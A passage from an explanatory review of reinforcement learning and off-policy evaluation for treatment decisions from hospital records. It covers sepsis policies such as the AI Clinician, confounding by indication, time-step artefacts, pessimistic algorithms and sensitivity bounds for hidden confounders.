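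Hospitals can also test whether using the model helps patients, even if its predictions are biased. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. These trials can take years, as Balcarcel and colleagues note, and by the time they end, changes in patients or treatments may have made the model out of date.

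## Treatment policies learned from hospital records, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning on hospital records to train algorithms that recommend treatments, a choice that prediction models leave to the doctor. Their main test case has been sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much fluid and vasopressor they give. They also tend to give more to sicker patients, so confounding by indication is widespread in sepsis records.

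### From a hospital chart to a decision problem

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients to show how to frame treatment as a reinforcement learning problem. They divided each stay into four-hour steps. The state summarizes the patient at one step, using 47 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 choices. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

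A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the average total reward that patients would collect under it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count a little less. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value. It adds up rewards over the whole stay because a treatment can help now and do harm later. For example, extra fluid may raise a patient's blood pressure today but later build up in the tissues and damage the organs.

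Summarizing a patient as a state can throw away the doctor's reason for acting, even if that reason is in the chart. It also makes the results unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. When they repeated the process on the same patients, changing only the random starting points for the clustering, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

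### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Trying an untested policy on patients would be dangerous, so researchers rely on off-policy evaluation. One method, importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the candidate policy would have done. Patient i's weight is

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where b is the behaviour policy, which the analyst has to estimate from the records. The probabilities in the denominator play the same role as those in the zidovudine study. If the candidate policy always recommends a single treatment, the numerator is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the calculation.

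Ordinary importance sampling averages wᵢGᵢ over all patients, where Gᵢ is the patient's total reward. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This version is slightly biased but much steadier. Either can depend on very few patients, which analysts measure with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about four. Long stays reduce it further. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each of 13 steps, they agree at every step for only about 1% of patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

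Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if a patient in state s gets action a and the candidate policy makes every later decision. The analyst starts with a rough guess at Q and computes a target for every step in the log:

target = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. The analyst then fits a new Q to these targets, and repeats the process until Q stops changing.

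Suppose the policy recommends fluids for patients with low blood pressure. Of the patients who got fluids, 60% became stable and 40% got worse. Among those who then got the treatment the policy recommends next, 90% of the stable patients and 50% of the worsening patients survived. The estimated survival is (0.6 × 90%) + (0.4 × 50%), or 74%. The method joins pieces of different patients' stays, so no single patient needs to have followed the policy throughout. It assumes that the state contains everything that matters for joining those pieces and that Q fits well.

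Doubly robust methods start from a model's estimate and use importance weights to correct its errors. The 2021 review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that these methods still depend on the effective sample size.

In sepsis, whether a learned policy appears to beat doctors can depend on the estimator. In their 2018 comparison, Gottesman and colleagues used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The spread of some unweighted estimates was many orders of magnitude wider than that range. A purely model-based estimate was about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 unless it also shortened stays. A weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy ahead of the doctors, but a weighted estimate that used no model showed no such lead.

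All of these methods assume sequential ignorability. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both produce the same wrong forecast as the naive learner for a policy of never treating. Importance sampling gives every untreated patient a weight of 2 and every treated patient a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is 500, which is large enough that an analyst checking it would see no sign of the error.

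### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known learned treatment policy, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units. For each patient, they extracted 48 variables in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours and sorted the results into 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

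The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to every other state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, estimates the value of every action under it, switches to the best action in each state and repeats until the policy stops changing. They repeated the whole process 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on Boston patients held back from training.

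In the other hospitals, weighted importance sampling gave the doctors' policy a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician 84.5. If we ignore the discount, those scores correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. That would be an extraordinary gain, given that Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%.

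The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors give very large doses to patients who are dying. Even if a rule recommended the same moderate dose to everyone, mortality could be high among patients who got much more.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

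Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician developers' own published results, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They attributed this to the evaluation method. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score. It barely lowers the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because the evaluation then gives that patient a weight close to zero.

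They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. It scored better than the doctors too, but it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on a small and unusual group of patients, and that one case proves little. They noted that the doctors in that case had tolerated a very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and thought external factors probably explained this. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the doctors had a reason for their choice that the data did not show.

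The reply argued that the no-drug policy scored well because weighted importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest. It argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This answers only the simplest version of the criticism. If the 750 states had captured how sick patients were, the few untreated patients in the severe states would have had large weights and represented the many treated ones. The no-drug policy's high score suggests that the states missed part of the severity, or that there were too few untreated patients in the severe states for the weights to correct for it. Either problem could also affect a policy that uses more vasopressor, if the patients whose treatment matched it were the healthier ones in each state.

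The reply included two further checks. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's recommended action more than 5% of the time. Most recommendations were therefore actions that doctors sometimes took, though in the other 237 states they took them 5% of the time or less. The researchers also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. But a model can accurately predict results under the existing policy and still be wrong about a new one, as the pneumonia models were.

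Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, and described off-policy evaluation as very difficult. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, which contain some of the strongest cautions. The guidelines recommend checking whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors. They also advise that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do has a larger effective sample size.

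### When the timing is wrong

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The average pressure for that step may look normal, so in the algorithm's data, the doctor appears to have given a vasopressor to a patient who didn't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

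*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined a similar problem with insulin. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 9:30, a nurse raises the insulin dose at 9:40, and the analyst uses a time step from 8:00 to 12:00. If the state is the average blood sugar over that step, it includes readings taken after the dose changed, so the algorithm chooses the treatment using data that already reflect some of its effects. The usual remedy is to take the state from the previous step, from 4:00 to 8:00. But then the nurse seems to have raised the dose when blood sugar was normal, and the jump seems to follow the insulin.

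Frost and colleagues examined real intensive care data in which a blood sugar reading prompted a change in insulin. When the data were divided into time steps of one to four hours, more than 70% of the pairs that fell within the same step ended up in the wrong order. The original record contained the reason for the treatment, but the processing hid it from the learner by making the reading look like a result of the insulin change.

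To measure the harm from coarse time steps, researchers trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes, in a simulator that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal tests. After training on four-hour steps, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the same data did not reveal this. With two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the algorithms achieved. With the original timing, it was reasonably accurate, and two of the three algorithms clearly beat the simulated clinician. However, the simulated clinicians made decisions at random times, whereas real ones act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the effect in hospitals could differ in size.

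Shorter time steps give doctors and the learned policy more chances to disagree, which leaves less usable data for evaluating the policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in 18,377 intensive care stays. In their more stable setup, policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps did slightly better overall. But on a test set of about 2,760 stays, the effective sample size was about 48 for the one-hour policy on one-hour data, compared with about 306 for the eight-hour policy on eight-hour data. Of the 16 comparisons in that setup, 15 had a confidence interval that included the doctors' score, so the study gives little sign that any of the policies would improve survival.

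Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out exactly when merging patients' histories into one record makes an evaluation impossible. For a single decision, let h be the full history the doctor saw. Merging is guaranteed to be safe only if the ratio

π(a | h) / b(a | h)

is the same for every history that ends up in the same record. Suppose frail and robust patients share a state and doctors treat the frail ones more often. A policy that uses only the state treats both alike, so the ratio differs between them. The merged records can then fit more than one value for the policy, and no number of extra patients will show which is right. By this standard, putting patients into 750 states can create confounding even if every one of the doctors' reasons was in the chart.

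### Pessimism about rare treatments

An algorithm that searches for the treatment with the best recorded results will often pick one that few patients received, because results from a small group can look good by chance. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which had almost no data against it.

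Pessimistic algorithms deal with this by marking down treatments that the data cover poorly. A simple version picks the action with the highest

Q̂(s, a) − c / √n(s, a)

where Q̂ is the estimated value, n is the number of times doctors took that action in that state, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose all four patients who got a rare treatment survived, as did 300 of the 400 who got the usual one. With c = 1, the rare treatment scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the usual one scores 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7, so the algorithm stays with the usual treatment.

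Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, works without counting. While fitting Q, it adds a penalty:

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)]

The first term grows when any action has a high estimated value, and the second offsets that increase for the action the doctor took. Values therefore stay low for actions that look good but rarely appear in the log. Sun and Tang used batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out actions whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold.

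These conservative methods don't correct the bias that arises when clinicians treat patients for a reason missing from the chart. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, 74.8% of treated patients survived and 85.6% of untreated ones did. Each group had 500 patients, so the simple penalty lowers both rates by about 4.5 percentage points, and the algorithm still recommends never treating. Conservative Q-learning would narrow the gap but still favour not treating. A larger log makes matters worse, because the penalty shrinks towards zero while the bias stays the same. Zhao (2026) writes in a review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that conservative methods reduce extrapolation but "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

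Strong enough pessimism can still limit the damage by keeping the algorithm close to what doctors do. At the extreme, the algorithm copies the doctors' treatment rates. In the example, this is better than never treating but worse than the doctors' own choices.

### An improvement that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a pessimistic algorithm and a recommended evaluation method can together produce a doubtful gain. The study used 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. The algorithm chose among six combinations of statins, which lower cholesterol, and drugs that prevent clots, once during acute care and again at discharge. The final reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided this score by six.

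Importance sampling was useless here, even with only two decisions per patient, because the effective sample size was 94, or 0.21% of the patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. He found that the learning algorithms' own estimates of their gain were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

With conservative Q-learning and a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from facts recorded before treatment, and replaced the final reward with

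r = −(disability − predicted disability) / 6

so that patients earned a reward for doing better than expected, rather than for having had a mild stroke. He corrected the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Disability at three months, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 (0.0058 to 0.0145) |
| Baseline prognosis removed from disability only | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) |
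| Baseline prognosis removed from both | 0.0025 (−0.0024 to 0.0075) |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | 0.0133 (0.0062 to 0.0205) |
| Disability at one year, baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 (−0.0050 to 0.0040) |

After full correction, the three-month gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Even the original gain was only about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

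The likely cause is severity that the registry had recorded. Patients with severe strokes get different treatment and end up more disabled, so a policy can score well by avoiding treatments that severely ill patients tend to receive. The correction subtracts the same amount from a patient's reward whichever treatment the patient gets, so it would have made no difference if the evaluation had already adjusted fully for baseline severity. The estimate changed a great deal, which suggests that the adjustment was incomplete. One reason may be that the prognosis model used 743 facts about each patient, while the learning algorithm's state contained only 421.

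Before the correction, Rhee had run a standard check for hidden reasons, the E-value. Like the calculations that Psaty and Connors made for heart drugs and catheters, it estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. Rhee's result was a risk ratio of about 18 for each link, which looks very reassuring. But the E-value concerns factors missing from the analysis, so it can't detect a failure to adjust properly for severity when severity is already included.

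The figure of 18 is also unreliable. E-values are designed for risk ratios, so Rhee had to convert a difference in policy values into a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error. As a result, the same tiny gain looks more robust when its standard error is smaller. Rhee reports that the E-value would be 36 or 302 under other assumptions about how many of his 15 repeated evaluations were independent.

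The correction has weaknesses too. Doctors' choices are partly predictable from baseline facts, so a model that predicts disability from those facts may also absorb some of the treatment's real benefit. Rhee estimates that this loss is at most 27%, and restoring it would raise the corrected gain only from 0.0025 to about 0.0034. A more serious problem is that the estimates are sensitive to how the reward is defined. When Rhee corrected only one part of the reward, the estimate fell to −0.0065. The 15 evaluations also reuse the same patients, so the p-values may be too small.

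All the patients came from a single registry of 20 large hospitals that mostly followed the same treatment guidelines, which left little room for improvement. Almost nothing in the state changed between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust every few hours. Its result shows that a small p-value from fitted Q-evaluation is weak evidence unless the researchers also check whether baseline severity is driving the reward. It does not show that learned policies for sepsis are wrong.

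### Tests on patients

Most learned treatment policies have never been tested prospectively. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, from 2016 to 2026, of healthcare policies learned from existing data. Three tested the policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only past records.

Insulin is one of the easier treatments to test, because blood sugar responds within hours. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tried a learned insulin policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened under ordinary care.

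In a 2025 retrospective study of septic shock, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues published a learned rule for when to add vasopressin, a drug that doctors usually start when a first vasopressor isn't enough. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded facts, patients whose treatment matched the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital compared with other patients. Doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions could bias that comparison in either direction, because the other patients include both those who got vasopressin late because they were deteriorating and those who never got it because they were recovering.

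A prospective study can have the same problem if it isn't randomized. A study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system in use in several hospitals, compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they confirmed later or not at all. Mortality was lower in the first group. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their decisions may have depended on how clear the patient's illness was or how busy the ward was.

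Randomization is more common in digital health. Zhao describes micro-randomized trials, in which a phone app repeatedly randomizes whether each person gets a message, such as a suggestion to take a walk. These trials usually measure an immediate response, such as whether the person walked. Finding out whether their health improves requires a different study.

Randomizing each dose of vasopressor would be much harder to justify, but a hospital could randomize access to the policy's recommendations, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest for prediction models. Doctors might accept, change, delay or ignore the advice, so the trial would measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors' responses, which can differ from the effect of the policy acting alone.

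## Bounding the influence of hidden reasons, 2018 to 2026

When the record lacks the doctor's reasons and nobody can run a trial, an analyst can still work out how strong those reasons would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It gives a range instead of a single estimate, and the range widens as the analyst assumes the hidden reasons had more influence. Since 2018, researchers have used it to choose treatment policies as well as to check estimates.

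### From cigarettes to the E-value

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that certain genes might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 with arithmetic. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and a hidden factor explained the whole difference, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. To see why, suppose a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, and it multiplies the risk of cancer by R. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

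(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

which can't exceed p₁/p₀, however large R is. Nobody knew of a gene with so strong a link to smoking.

Paul Rosenbaum, who worked out the theory of the propensity score with Donald Rubin, later developed a way to bound the influence of hidden reasons in matched pairs. Each pair contains two people with the same recorded facts, only one of whom gets the treatment. Without hidden reasons, each was equally likely to be treated. Rosenbaum lets a hidden reason make one person's odds of treatment up to Γ times the other's, and asks how large Γ must be before chance could explain the result. A 1960s study matched heavy smokers with non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless, Γ would have to reach a value between 5 and 6 to make that result plausible.

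The E-value, which Rhee used in his stroke study, is a 2017 proposal by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding. To explain an observed risk ratio RR, a hidden factor equally linked to treatment and outcome would need a risk ratio of E with each:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts, treated patients die 1.75 times as often as untreated ones, so the E-value is 2.9. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by five, so both of its associations exceed that value.

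### A limit on the doctor's odds

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, brought this kind of reasoning to policy learning. They adopted a variant of Rosenbaum's model by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. Let e(x) be the probability of treatment given the chart, and e(x, u) the probability given the chart and the hidden reason u. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how far apart the two can be:

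1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means that no hidden reason affects treatment. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 based on the chart alone, 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ is 4. Rosenbaum's version compares severe patients directly with mild ones and would give 16. Values from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

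A limit on the odds is also a limit on the inverse-probability weights. The weight is W = 1/e, and W − 1 is the odds against the treatment the patient received. If W̃ is the weight the analyst calculates from the chart, the true weight must satisfy

1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

Every patient in the example has a calculated weight of 2, so the true weights lie between 1.25 and 5. They must also average 2 in each group, because each group of 500, treated or untreated, represents all 1,000 patients. At most a fifth of each group can therefore have a weight of 5, in which case the rest must have 1.25.

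To find the highest possible death rate if everyone is treated, the analyst gives the largest weights to patients who died. Of the 126 treated patients who died, 100 get a weight of 5 and the other 26 get 1.25. This gives 532.5 deaths per thousand, or 53.3%. For the lowest rate, all 126 get a weight of 1.25, which gives 15.8%. The same steps for the 72 untreated patients who died give a highest rate of 36% and a lowest rate of 9%.

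| Sensitivity parameter | Death rate if everyone is treated | Death rate if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden reason) | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.0% to 31.5% | 12.0% to 18.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% to 37.8% | 10.8% to 21.6% |
| 4 | 15.8% to 53.3% | 9.0% to 36.0% |
| No limit | 12.6% to 62.6% | 7.2% to 57.2% |

The true rates are 18% and 24%. With Γ = 4, both fall inside their ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the two policies. With Γ = 1.5, the ranges don't overlap, and an analyst would confidently pick the wrong policy. Data from more patients would not fix either problem, because the ranges already ignore chance error. The last row puts no limit on the hidden reason, like the bounds the economist Charles Manski derived in 1990. Such bounds are valid but can never show which of two treatments is better.

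Treating everyone would kill 53.3%, the top of the range, only if the doctor, unlike the one in the example, withheld the drug mainly from people it would kill. An analyst who is sure that the doctor tends to treat sicker patients can rule that out. The treated patients' death rate of 25.2% is then the highest possible rate if everyone were treated, and the untreated patients' 14.4% is the lowest possible rate if nobody were. The ranges shrink to 15.8–25.2% for treating everyone and 14.4–36% for treating nobody, but they still overlap.

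### Doing no worse than a baseline

Kallus and Zhou's method starts from a baseline policy π₀, usually the current standard of care, and looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret:

minimize over π: max over allowed W of [V(π; W) − V(π₀; W)]

Here V is the expected harm, such as a death rate, when the weights are W. The worst weights for a given π are easy to find. The computer sorts the patients in each treatment group by how much they count against π relative to the baseline, gives everyone above some cut-off the maximum weight and everyone below it the minimum, and searches for the cut-off that makes π look worst. It then adjusts π slightly to reduce that regret, and repeats.

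The baseline has zero regret against itself, so the method replaces it only with a policy that looks better under every allowed set of weights. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough to cover the hidden reasons' real influence, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows.

In the example with Γ = 4, the method keeps whichever baseline it is given, because switching from treating everyone to treating no one might raise the death rate by 20 points, and the reverse switch might raise it by 44. With Γ = 1.5 and a baseline of treating everyone, the method switches to treating no one. It calculates that this will lower the death rate by at least three points, but the rate rises by six.

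Kallus and Zhou tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative. They learned policies from 48,458 women in its observational cohort and evaluated them on 13,594 women in its hormone trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, adjusted by an invented benefit for women on hormones, which they varied. When the invented benefit was moderate, policies from ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody. The robust policies avoided that harm and, for some values of Γ, did better than treating nobody. When hormones helped nearly everyone, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than ordinary weighting. Since the benefit was invented and the outcome was blood pressure, the test doesn't show that the method would have prevented the mistake about hormones and heart disease.

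The guarantee is also limited because the baseline must be a rule that uses only recorded facts. In the example, the rule of this kind closest to the doctor's behaviour is the copier's, which treats half the patients at random. Under that rule 21% of patients die, compared with 19.8% under the doctor. A policy could therefore beat the copier's rule and still do worse than the doctor. The log contains the doctor's own death rate, free of confounding, so a hospital can compare a policy with the doctor separately. With Γ = 4, neither treating everyone nor treating no one is certain to do at least as well as the doctor.

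### Small influences at every step

The influence of hidden reasons is much harder to bound when a doctor makes many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example in which the treatment has no effect. A hidden coin toss determines whether each patient does well and slightly influences every treatment decision. The paper uses Rosenbaum's version of Γ, which compares patients with different hidden reasons.

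Suppose Γ is 1.2 and there are 20 decisions. At each one, a patient who will do well has a 52.3% chance of treatment, and a patient who will do badly has a 47.7% chance. That difference would be hard to notice in a single decision, but among patients treated all 20 times, 86% do well, compared with 14% of those never treated. The odds of a good outcome look about 38 times (1.2²⁰) as high with constant treatment as with none. An importance sampling estimate would include that difference in the treatment's effect, even with unlimited data.

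Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is almost always unreliable if hidden reasons can affect every decision. They get useful bounds by assuming that hidden reasons affect only one decision, at a known time. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore its treatment, but afterwards a trained team follows protocols based on recorded vital signs.

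Even then, a crude bound is too wide. It divides every good result by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ, as though all patients could be unrepresentative in the worst direction at once. The researchers' tighter bound requires the adjustments to average out, like the weights that had to average 2 in the example. To compute it, they fit a model that predicts the final result from the history before the confounded decision. The fitting penalizes overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the model towards the bad results.

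The test of these bounds used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and up to five decisions per patient. It compared two policies that were identical except that one always started antibiotics at once and the other never did. The first was better in the simulator. In the simulated records, a hidden variable linked to recovery influenced the first antibiotic decision, so ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. With a true Γ of 5, a patient's chance of getting antibiotics was about 69% or 31%, depending on that variable. The tighter bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the crude bounds stopped showing this at 1.75, far below the true value.

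In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation picked the worse of two policies when Γ was 2, and the new bounds correctly cast doubt on that choice. In both simulators, hidden reasons affected exactly one decision. The researchers report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps, and that allowing even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method. The one-decision assumption would be hard to defend when a doctor adjusts vasopressors every few hours based on how the patient looks.

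### Hidden reasons that change from step to step

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, allow hidden reasons at every step but assume that they don't persist. Each step brings a new hidden factor that doesn't depend on earlier factors or treatments. This assumption lets them modify fitted Q-iteration, a relative of fitted Q-evaluation that learns the best policy instead of scoring a given one. Where the usual method averages its targets, theirs uses a worst case:

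Q(s, a) = α × (average) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of results)

where α = e + (1 − e)/Γ and e is the probability that doctors choose action a in state s. They use Tan's version of Γ. In the example, Γ = 4 and e = 0.5, so α is 0.625 and the worst fifth of results count extra. Of the treated patients, 74.8% survived, and everyone in the worst fifth died. The worst-case survival is therefore 0.625 × 74.8%, or 46.8%, which matches the 53.3% death rate found with weights. An analyst needs only standard regression software to apply the formula to detailed patient records.

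The effect of hidden reasons over time depends on how patients' conditions develop. In a simplified model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou find that the gap between ordinary and worst-case estimates grows in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances fade, but exponentially if they build on themselves. The gap grows only with the logarithm of Γ. This is more hopeful than the coin-toss example, in which the same hidden fact influenced all 20 decisions, but it assumes that hidden facts don't persist from one decision to the next, and undiagnosed heart failure does. The assumption is partly testable, because if it holds, the current recorded state should be enough to predict the next one without earlier history.

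The researchers applied the method to intensive care records of sepsis patients, using the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. A patient scored +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for dying. The ordinary learned policy looked good for the great majority of patients, but with Γ = 2 its worst-case average was slightly below zero, so it might do more harm than good. A policy trained for the worst case kept this average above zero. About 1,000 starting states still had a worst-case score of −1 or lower under that policy, compared with about 1,600 under the ordinary one. By Γ = 3, even the policy trained for the worst case had mostly negative values.

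Those results are good evidence that the apparent success of learned sepsis policies is fragile, but the method may exaggerate the worst case. With more than two treatments, it assumes the hidden factor is as damaging as possible for each treatment separately, and these worst cases may not be able to occur together.

Worst-case estimates can also guide an experiment. In simulations, Bruns-Smith and Zhou used a confounded log to calculate an upper limit on how good each action might be, then gave these limits to a learning algorithm that could try actions itself. The algorithm learned faster than it did without the log, because it spent less time on actions that could not be worth trying. When they gave it the log's ordinary estimates instead, it did much worse than an algorithm with no log.

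Alizée Pace and colleagues took a less formal approach in 2024 with Delphic offline reinforcement learning. They train several models that all fit the log but differ in what the hidden factor does, and penalize actions whose estimated value varies across the models. More data doesn't remove this variation, unlike the uncertainty about rare treatments that ordinary pessimism addresses. The approach is a heuristic without theoretical guarantees, as Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*.

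### Sharper bounds and two kinds of caution

A bound is sharp if no tighter one is valid under the same assumptions. Kallus and Zhou require the weights to average out over each treatment group as a whole. Hess and colleagues require them to average out among patients with the same recorded facts, which rules out some impossible worst cases. They also derive a formula for the worst case, which replaces a computer search for a cut-off. Small errors in the propensity scores can shift that cut-off for every patient.

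They compared the methods on simulated patients, scoring each policy by how much it lowered expected harm relative to random treatment. When confounding was mild (a true Γ of 2), ordinary weighting did best, with a reduction of 1.31, against 1.21 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 1.12 for the new one. When confounding was strong (a true Γ of 6), the new method did best, with a reduction of 0.89, against 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.09 for ordinary weighting. As the assumed Γ rose, Kallus and Zhou's method fell back to its baseline, while the new one kept finding improvements.

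For a more realistic test, Hess and colleagues used the International Stroke Trial, which randomized patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method found the best policy with Γ set to 24, although the deletions could have changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about two or three. The value of Γ that gives the best policy can therefore be far from the true one, at least in this test.

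Even with better estimates, someone must choose which harm the policy should limit. Hess and colleagues minimize the worst-case harm, while Kallus and Zhou minimize the worst-case harm relative to a baseline. The example of 1,000 patients shows that these goals are not equivalent, although Hess and colleagues describe them as such. With Γ = 4, the worst-case death rate is 53.3% if everyone is treated and 36% if no one is, so minimizing it means never treating. The naive learner makes the same choice, as would Bruns-Smith and Zhou's algorithm, and it results in 60 more deaths per thousand patients than treating everyone. A hospital that already treated everyone and used Kallus and Zhou's criterion would continue to do so. Minimizing the worst case ensures only that the death rate won't exceed 36%, which is little protection when the doctor's rate is 19.8%.

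### Reviewing what happened to one patient

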